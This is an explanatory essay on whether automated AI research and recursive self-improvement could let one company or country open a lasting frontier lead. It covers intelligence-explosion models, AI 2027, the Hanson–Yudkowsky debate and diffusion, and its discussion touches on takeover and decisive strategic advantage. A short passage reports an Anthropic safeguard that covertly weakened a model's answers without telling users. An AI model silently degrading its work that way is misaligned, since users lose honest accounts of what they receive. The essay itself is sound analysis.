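# Whether automated AI research could reopen a large lead at the frontier

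## What a frontier lead is and how automated research could change it

The frontier of artificial intelligence consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A developer holds a frontier lead when its best system outperforms everyone else's. In 2026 these leads were short. The strongest companies stayed within months of one another, and models that anyone could download followed some months behind. The same companies were handing more and more of their research to AI systems. An AI that speeds up AI research helps its owner build a better AI sooner, which speeds up the research further, and a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. But rivals might also keep copying each advance about as quickly as before, in which case all developers would move faster without any of them pulling far ahead.

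Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of such a loop to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, without additional chips. Good was comparing machines with people, and his argument does not address how one developer would fare against another. An explosion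 that reached every developer in the same month would not change their ranking.

The size of the lead matters for two risks. Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and escape human control. Power-concentration risk is the risk that a few people use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that faster research would leave people less time to notice a misbehaving system. They also warn that faster research could widen the gap between the systems inside companies and those the public can use, so that outsiders would have less chance to manage the risks and the leading companies would gain power over everyone else.

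### Who the leader is

"The leader" may be one company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It may be the few laboratories that keep their best models closed, as a group, compared with the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. It may also be a country, in practice the United States compared with China.

Published figures differ in which of these leads they measure. The news site MeriTalk cites a comparison between countries from Stanford's AI Index, in which the top American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that compares open models with closed ones and puts the open ones four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study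 from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and does not include companies.

The three meanings are linked because each compares the best model on either side. If one American company draws further ahead of every rival in the world, the leads of the closed laboratories and the United States grow too, because its model is both the best closed model and the best American one. But the United States could have a large lead without any one company having one. Five American laboratories could stay level by hiring one another's staff and matching one another's releases, while all five pulled further ahead of the Chinese developers of open-weight models. That would be fairly reassuring to someone worried about a single chief executive with unchecked power, but not to the Chinese government.

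### Lag in months, gap in capability

People measure a lead in two ways. Calendar lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching the same level. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's best system is than the rival's on the same day.

Take an index of capability on which the leader stands at 100 and every developer gains 2 points a month. A rival 4 months behind stands at 92, so the gap is 8 points. At a steady pace the gap is just the ground the leader has covered during the lag:

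capability gap = leader's pace × calendar lag

Now suppose AI doubles everyone's pace to 4 points a month. If the lag stays at 4 months, the gap grows from 8 points to 16, so the lead has grown in capability but not in time. If the gap stays at 8 points, the lag falls from 4 months to 2, so the lead has shrunk only in time.

Which of these happens depends on when the rival gets its own speed-up. If both developers double their pace on the same day, the gap stays at 8 points, and within two months the rival is only two months behind. If the rival picks up the leader's new methods after the usual four-month delay, the leader improves twice as fast as the rival during those four months, and the gap grows by another 8 points. From then on, the gap stays at 16 points and the lag at four months.

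If the rival never speeds up, the gap and the lag both grow without limit, but the lag starts growing later. For the first four months, the rival is reaching levels that the leader passed at the old pace, so the lag stays at four months while the gap doubles.

| Change of pace | Time since the leader sped up | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: both gain 2 points a month | – | 4 months | 8 points |
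| Both double on the same day | 2 months | 2 months | 8 points |
| Rival doubles 4 months after the leader | 4 months | 4 months | 16 points |
| Only the leader doubles | 4 months | 4 months | 16 points |
| Only the leader doubles | 12 months | 8 months | 32 points |

Two rows of the table are identical, although they lead to quite different futures. A steady calendar lag is therefore weak evidence that the leader has not accelerated, because an acceleration does not show up in that measure until one full lag later.

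The research organisation Epoch AI computes both the lag and the gap for open-weight models, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). To calculate the lag on a given day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap is the best overall score minus the best open-weight score. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points, which happen to match the first row of the table. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher, rather than statistically tie, to count as having caught up.

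A short time lag can coexist with a sizeable gap in scores. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Index points are also a rough unit. A step from 92 to 100 may not have the same practical value as a step from 142 to 150, and *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models on each side have.

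### How rivals follow, and what they cannot see

Fast following means reaching a leader's level soon after it does, usually at lower cost, by using what the leader has shown or leaked. Diffusion is the wider process by which models, methods and know-how spread from the leader to others. It happens through published papers, employees who change jobs, and the knowledge that something works, which lets rivals avoid dead ends. Releasing a model's weights is the most complete form of diffusion because it gives others the finished model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs to gain some of its skill without repeating the work that produced it.

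Matching an earlier model can take much less computation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. The two score 150 and 148 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

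That arithmetic is one use of compute, the computing power developers need to train models, run them and test research ideas. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that serves more customers has less left for experiments. A rival can learn a method quickly, but it has to buy or rent chips.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including ones it has not released. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies often start working with new models before release. They point out that a company whose advantage rests on automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. During that time, rivals cannot distil the model because they cannot query it.

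Internal deployment also makes public measurements understate the lead. For example, if the leader holds every model back for three months, its rival releases immediately, and public scores show a lag of four months, the true lag is seven months. Epoch AI's comparison includes only models with enough public test results, which Epoch gives as one reason its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models.

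### What there is to automate

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, in part or in full. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long calculations. Someone has to write the code and assemble the data, train two small models that differ only in the mix, watch the runs for crashes, and then judge whether the improvement is real and would survive in a much larger model. If the answer is yes, the change goes into the big training run that produces the next flagship, where a mistake is far more expensive.

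These jobs differ in how readily AI can take them over. Toner and colleagues rank them from easiest to hardest to automate: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Anthropic has since published an internal experiment that touches on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is progress, but choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than setting the direction of a research programme, which AI still seems some way from doing.

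Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) breaks the work down much further, into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task is rated from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close human direction; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. On this scale, a laboratory can be highly automated in one phase and barely automated in another.

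OpenAI fitted that description in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) into Epoch AI's phases. It reports growth in every kind of work between January and August, with high-level planning still a minimal share. OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to scale up. Agents' performance was uneven even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for the systems that serve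 its models.

Patchiness matters because of a piece of arithmetic that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than it would without. Let AI take over tasks that used to fill a share *p* of the time a project takes, and do them *s* times as fast:

research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 80% and *s* at 10, the project takes 28% of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 5, because people would still need as long as before to do the remaining fifth. At 95%, the maximum speed-up is 20. A developer that has automated 95% of its tasks could therefore, in principle, move four times as fast as one that has automated 80%, although the two percentages look close. The formula is crude because it assumes that tasks run one after another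 and that there are always enough chips, but it shows why the last part of the work to be automated could matter more for a lead than all the coding automated before it.

Full automation of AI research may be hard to reach. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. If AI did take over all the work, human labour would no longer limit the pace of research, but compute still would. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder summarises it, compute is the only limit.

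### The question and three answers

If one developer automates most of its research before the others do, it could pull away faster than they can copy it. Sytsma sets out three positions on this question for rival economies, and they apply to companies with little change. Some people expect the leader to pull away, because each improvement in its AI brings the next one sooner and the leader makes several before anyone can copy the first. Others expect the field to stay close, because models, methods and staff keep reaching rivals and a shortage of compute limits how much the leader can speed up. A third view is that the lead widens where the feedback from better AI to faster research is stronger than the diffusion of advances to rivals, and closes again where it is weaker.

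## The case that a leader would pull away

The oldest form of this argument compares the leader's head start with the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was unsure how long this change would take but thought days or weeks plausible. If the change takes two weeks and the nearest rival is two months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. A head start of months could then be enough to overcome every competitor.

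Bostrom called the result a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives his definition as an edge in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Other writers have applied the idea to states. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage.

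In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could end up able to take over even if AI improves gradually. He put the chance at 30% or more. People who expect gradual improvement tend to find this far-fetched. They picture several projects advancing side by side, trading with and stealing from one another, with none far enough ahead to dominate.

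Kokotajlo pointed to naval history, in which iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and something similar happened again within a decade or so. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, although no country ever got that far ahead. The researcher Paul Christiano expected AI to bring change 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did. At that pace, the equivalent lead would be four months to three years, which technology companies sometimes have.

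In Kokotajlo's model, a project can build a large lead even if its rivals together discover far more ideas. Each project either publishes its ideas or keeps them private. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use the private ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most ideas to work with. Since ideas help produce further ideas, its hoard also grows fastest. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up along with the technology, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb.

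Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument after realizing he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is more as if a strong tailwind were pushing both cars, so that the distance grows slightly while the lead in seconds shrinks a great deal. The capability gap can therefore widen while the calendar lag stays the same or falls.

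Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough if progress were that fast, and that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he allowed that it might. If the reader was right, a constant lag in time offers little protection, and what matters is how sharply progress accelerates.

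### Why progress might accelerate

Eth and Davidson tried to work that out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the moment when AI can do all the work of AI research and assume the stock of chips stays fixed from then on, so only software can improve: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools built around a model.

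Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can afterwards run a great many copies as automated researchers. Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. But they would need less computation as software improved. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that automated researchers might cut this to a month or two.

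Whether progress would then keep getting faster depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the easy improvements are found first, so each new one takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

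Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would add up to only eight months, so in theory software would become infinitely good by then. Physical limits would prevent that by slowing progress at some point, but software might improve enormously first.

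The dividing line is a doubling of the work. If each improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson capture this in a number *r*, the returns to software research: how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it, so

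length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 every doubling takes equally long. At *r* = 3 each takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days. At *r* = 0.7 each takes 35% longer than the last, so after a first doubling of a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even at that slowing pace, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year. A developer that automated its research a few months early could therefore gain a lot of ground even with *r* below 1.

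To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI had done this for computer vision, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort, and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures measure efficiency and mostly leave out improvements in what AI can do, so Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more chips to experiment with every year and the automated researchers in this model would not.

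That range has 1 in the middle. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way. Training each new model takes months, which could hold up the process, but they argue that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. They think long training runs are more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

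### How much progress would fit into a year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of the acceleration. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and simulate how its software improves while its compute stays constant. They also assume the company never pauses to check whether its models are safe.

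They add three things to the earlier model. Software progress jumps by some factor on the day the research becomes automatic. Software has a ceiling, and *r* falls towards zero as it gets closer. And extra researchers get in one another's way, so doubling their number does not double the pace. A number *p* stands for this last effect, and it changes the formula to

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

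Davidson and Houlden do not know the right value of any of these inputs, so they give each one a range, draw values at random many times, and count how often each outcome occurs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
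| Effect of adding researchers, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years does. These years are measured at the recent pace of AI progress as a whole, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to added compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore equals six years of ordinary software research. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text, from the model behind the first ChatGPT.

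With the middle values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which would cut the software doubling time from three months to about eleven days. Acceleration after the jump adds little, because each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, and doublings stop getting shorter once *r* has fallen to 1. The size of a lead would then depend mostly on how much later the rival makes the same jump.

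The inputs depend heavily on judgement. The size of the jump rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. For the middle value of *r*, Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision, double it to allow for improved capabilities, raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, and then lower it in three steps to 1.2. A different judgement at any one step could push it below 1. They compare the model to a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. They defend a looser conclusion, that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as in recent years and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

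### Two developers on the same curve

Each model describes a single developer, so neither shows what happens to a lead. The two developers in the earlier example are at 100 and 92 points and each gain 2 points a month, so the rival is four months behind. If the leader now automates its research and its progress doubles with each four-month period, it gains 16 points in the first period, 32 in the second and 64 in the third. It then reaches the ceiling at 212 and stops. The rival automates four months after the leader and follows exactly the same path.

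| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Rival | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 4 months | 8 points |
| 4 | 116 | 100 | 4 months | 16 points |
| 8 | 148 | 116 | 4 months | 32 points |
| 12 | 212 | 148 | 4 months | 64 points |
| 16 | 212 | 212 | 4 months | 0 points |

The rival reaches every level four months after the leader, including the last one. Yet after a year it is 64 points behind, which would have been 32 months of work at the old pace. Four months later it has caught up. A real ceiling would probably slow the leader gradually, so the gap would close more slowly, but it would still close.

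In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of progress at the recent pace fits into four months or less. A rival following the same curve four months later would then, at some point, be at least three years behind by that measure. In about 10% of the simulations, it would be ten years behind. These odds apply only once AI can do all of the research, and the gaps assume that the rival copies nothing in the meantime.

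So a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if its lead in calendar time didn't grow, provided it could use that lead before its rivals caught up a few months later. It might break into their computers, for example, or help its government build weapons that nobody else could match. Designing the weapons might take weeks, but building them in large numbers takes factories and time, so Bostrom's argument is strongest where a leader could act with software alone.

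### What would lengthen the lag

For the lag itself to grow, the rival has to move along the curve more slowly than the leader did. The simplest cause would be a difference in compute. Suppose the rival in the example has fewer chips and takes six months to complete each stage that took the leader four. It trails the leader by six months at 116, eight months at 148 and ten months at 212. The lag has grown from four months to ten, even though both developers have fully automated their research. The leader might also find it easier to add chips, since being in front attracts customers and investors.

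Secrecy can also widen the lag, but only if the rival was relying on the leader's ideas. If both companies discover everything for themselves and publish nothing, they advance at the same pace and the lag stays at four months. But suppose the rival had been getting a third of its improvements by copying the leader. When the leader stops publishing and keeps its best models to itself, the rival drops to two-thirds of the leader's pace, and the lag grows as it did with the chip shortage.

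A leader can also act against its rivals directly. Kokotajlo mentions companies that use a technological lead to lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. A government can go further by refusing to sell chips to a rival country or by sabotaging its data centres.

### Fixing a national lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the argument to countries, and his version centers on restricting chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that export controls could stop China from getting them. If they did, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He wrote that this temporary lead might turn into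 a "durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI.

Amodei returned to the idea a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time as a danger. Each generation of AI can help design and train the next, so whoever is ahead may increase their lead until it is hard for anyone to catch up. He called this a "runaway advantage" and wanted to make sure no authoritarian country gained it first. He said the process had already begun at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code. He thought that within one or two years, one generation of AI might build the next on its own.

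Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains how an advantage in chips would compound. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its algorithms. Those improvements make all its chips more productive, and the benefit increases as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

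Anthropic describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres and prevents them from distilling American models. By 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States does none of this, and Chinese developers remain only a few months behind.

American developers use AI to improve AI in both of these futures, but they have a long lead in only one. Anthropic's scenarios therefore suggest that self-improvement would not widen the lead if Chinese developers could still get chips and learn from American models. The figure of 12 to 24 months is a judgement, not the output of a model, and it comes from a company that competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. Even if the figure is right, it describes a lead for American laboratories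 as a group, not for any one of them.

### The leader in AI 2027

The best-known account of a single company in the lead is a story, *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how they thought superhuman AI might arrive. The leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. The main Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

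OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace, and OpenBrain keeps that model to itself. Agent-3 follows in March and can do any coding task better than the best human engineers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress rises to only four times its pace without AI, because the other parts of research hold it back, much as in Amdahl's law.

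*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to added compute, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress about two and a half times as fast. Each month, the leader would gain a month and a half of progress at the old pace over a rival without AI assistance. OpenBrain, the leader in the scenario, gains less than that because its rivals have AI assistants too. Its lead also fluctuates. Several competitors match its older public model in early 2026, and by late 2026 the others seem to be catching up again when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-1.

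In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's lead over China nearly disappears in February 2027, when Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2 in under two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese have cut their main data centre off from outside networks. OpenBrain gets ahead again with Agent-3 the following month.

*AI 2027* treats its forecasts for after 2026 as much less certain than its earlier ones, and says the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

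Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, warns that a leader is in danger if its rivals can see that it is about to pull away. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China would then have a strong reason to do something drastic before the three months were up, and Alexander gives missile strikes on American data centres as an example. He also sees a chance that both governments would recognise the danger early enough to make a deal.

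## The case that rivals would keep up

If a company's AI can do the company's research, it can do research for anyone else with access to it. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, raised this as an objection to Amodei's claim that self-improvement could make a national lead last. In Whitfill's example, a company's model trains a better one, which trains a third. A rival with access to the third model then uses it to train a fourth. The rival is now ahead, and has spent far less on research because it didn't pay to develop the first three.

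The follower would probably not end up ahead, because the leader had the third model first and has probably started on a fourth by the time anyone else can use the third. The follower also has to pay for the chips to train its own fourth model, and it lacks the leader's private code and data. Even so, a leader that sells its best model loses much of what it gained by automating, because its rivals get the latest AI researcher for the price of a subscription. Whitfill therefore asked what legal or technical means a leader would have to stop competitors from using its model this way.

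### Keeping the best model from rivals

A leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell customers something less useful to a rival, such as a weaker general model, a strong model for one narrow task, or finished products that the AI has made. It could also ration access. If running a team of automated researchers takes an enormous amount of computation, the leader could sell each customer enough for ordinary work but too little for a research programme.

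The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that a project that isolates itself stops others from building on its gains, but also gives up revenue that would help it grow. Frontier developers need that revenue to buy chips, so a leader could more easily afford to hold a model back for a few months than for good. If progress were fast, though, a few months might be enough to open a large lead.

Anthropic tried another method when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company added classifiers, programs that scan requests, to catch attempts at distillation and work on frontier AI development. Frontier development includes tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers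 a classifier goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might have weaker safeguards.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the first version of this safeguard deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, also objected to the restriction itself. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that anyone who wants to slow self-improvement should instead bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop moving while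 the others caught up.

Anthropic's classifiers show that a leader has legal and technical means to refuse to help its rivals, but they may not slow rivals much. A customer who triggers one in the app still gets help from Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best widely available model until Fable 5 came out. A determined rival could try to split its work into harmless-looking pieces, or go to another company. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, refusals would work only if all of them refused the same requests.

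### Why copying costs less than inventing

A follower doesn't need the leader's best model if it can copy the leader's results, which is usually cheaper than producing them. It knows the goal is reachable, so it doesn't risk its budget on something that may be impossible. It may also know which approaches failed. If the leader tried forty changes to its training method and three worked, a follower that learns which three can skip the other thirty-seven. The saving could be large, since Epoch AI has found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

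The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that by 2026 better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a developer that waits a year can do the same job with 40% of the computation, and any fall in chip prices would reduce the cost further. A follower benefits only if it obtains the better algorithms or finds them itself.

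Followers can automate their research too. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model had helped to build itself. Anthropic was using Claude similarly, and both companies sell their coding agents to the public. A developer that buys one gets a tool that took the seller several generations to build. If the developer's research speeds up by the same amount as the leader's, but four months later, the developer stays four months behind, like the second developer in the earlier example. Hanson argues more generally that feedback from better software to faster research helps one project pull ahead only if it works much better inside that project than outside.

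The feedback may also be too weak for any company to pull far ahead. Cunningham, Whitfill and others estimate that progress would accelerate without more chips or people if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared in early 2025, which is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much Claude helps them. But they think the effect is getting stronger, and they warn that if progress did accelerate, a small difference in technical skill between companies could become a large difference in power. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

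### Whether one project could outrun the world

Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single project is likely to race ahead of everyone else. He debated the question online that year with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the exchange was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They differed most over the chance that one AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

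Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought few investors would believe this, and he asked why anyone should believe it of an AI project. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

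Hanson argues that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Likewise, he thinks a mind is good at many things because it contains many good parts, as a city does, and that nobody can improve all of them at once with a better master plan. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that innovation in general consists mostly of small steps. If he is right, a developer that makes 5% of the world's discoveries and shares nothing will lose to a community that shares the other 95%.

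Hanson also sees a historical trend towards less lopsided gains. When farming spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population, because the people already living there learned to farm in time. The Industrial Revolution was less lopsided still, and Britain gained little advantage over its neighbours in Western Europe. Hanson gives two main reasons. As people get better at sharing information, they can adopt a new method instead of being displaced by those who have it. And as economies come to depend on one another, a winner's suppliers and customers gain too.

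Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools affected too small a part of the work. Copying and pasting saves time at the keyboard, but Engelbart could not improve the part of the brain that comes up with good arguments. By his calculation, if a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by 0.5%. If it produces everything itself, as an AI that did all its own research would, the same improvement raises its progress by 50%. Yudkowsky also doubted that many weaker minds add up to a stronger one. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one person can.

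Parts of both positions have held up poorly. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks very unlikely in 2026. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant notes that computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied. That makes a takeover from someone's basement less plausible. It also weakens Hanson's argument, which was about a project with a tiny share of the world's resources, but the leading AI companies have a large share of the chips and researchers in their field, and each has only a few serious rivals.

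Hanson could be right about the takeover even if a company gained a large lead. His forecast was about a different technology, digital copies of human brains. He could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead, and he expected it to start selling copies despite the risk of leaks because the income would be irresistible. Even a one-year lead would be much longer than the leads of 2026.

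### Diminishing returns to scale

A poorer developer might also narrow a richer one's lead because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. The frontier developer multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips, which provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computation 2.8 times as effective each year.

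They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. It depends on effective compute *C*, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and halving the distance to that floor takes almost 90 times as much compute. The frontier developer gets close to the floor first and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer is still improving. With these values, the gap between them peaks after a little more than three years:

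| Years since the start | Frontier developer's spending | Meek developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
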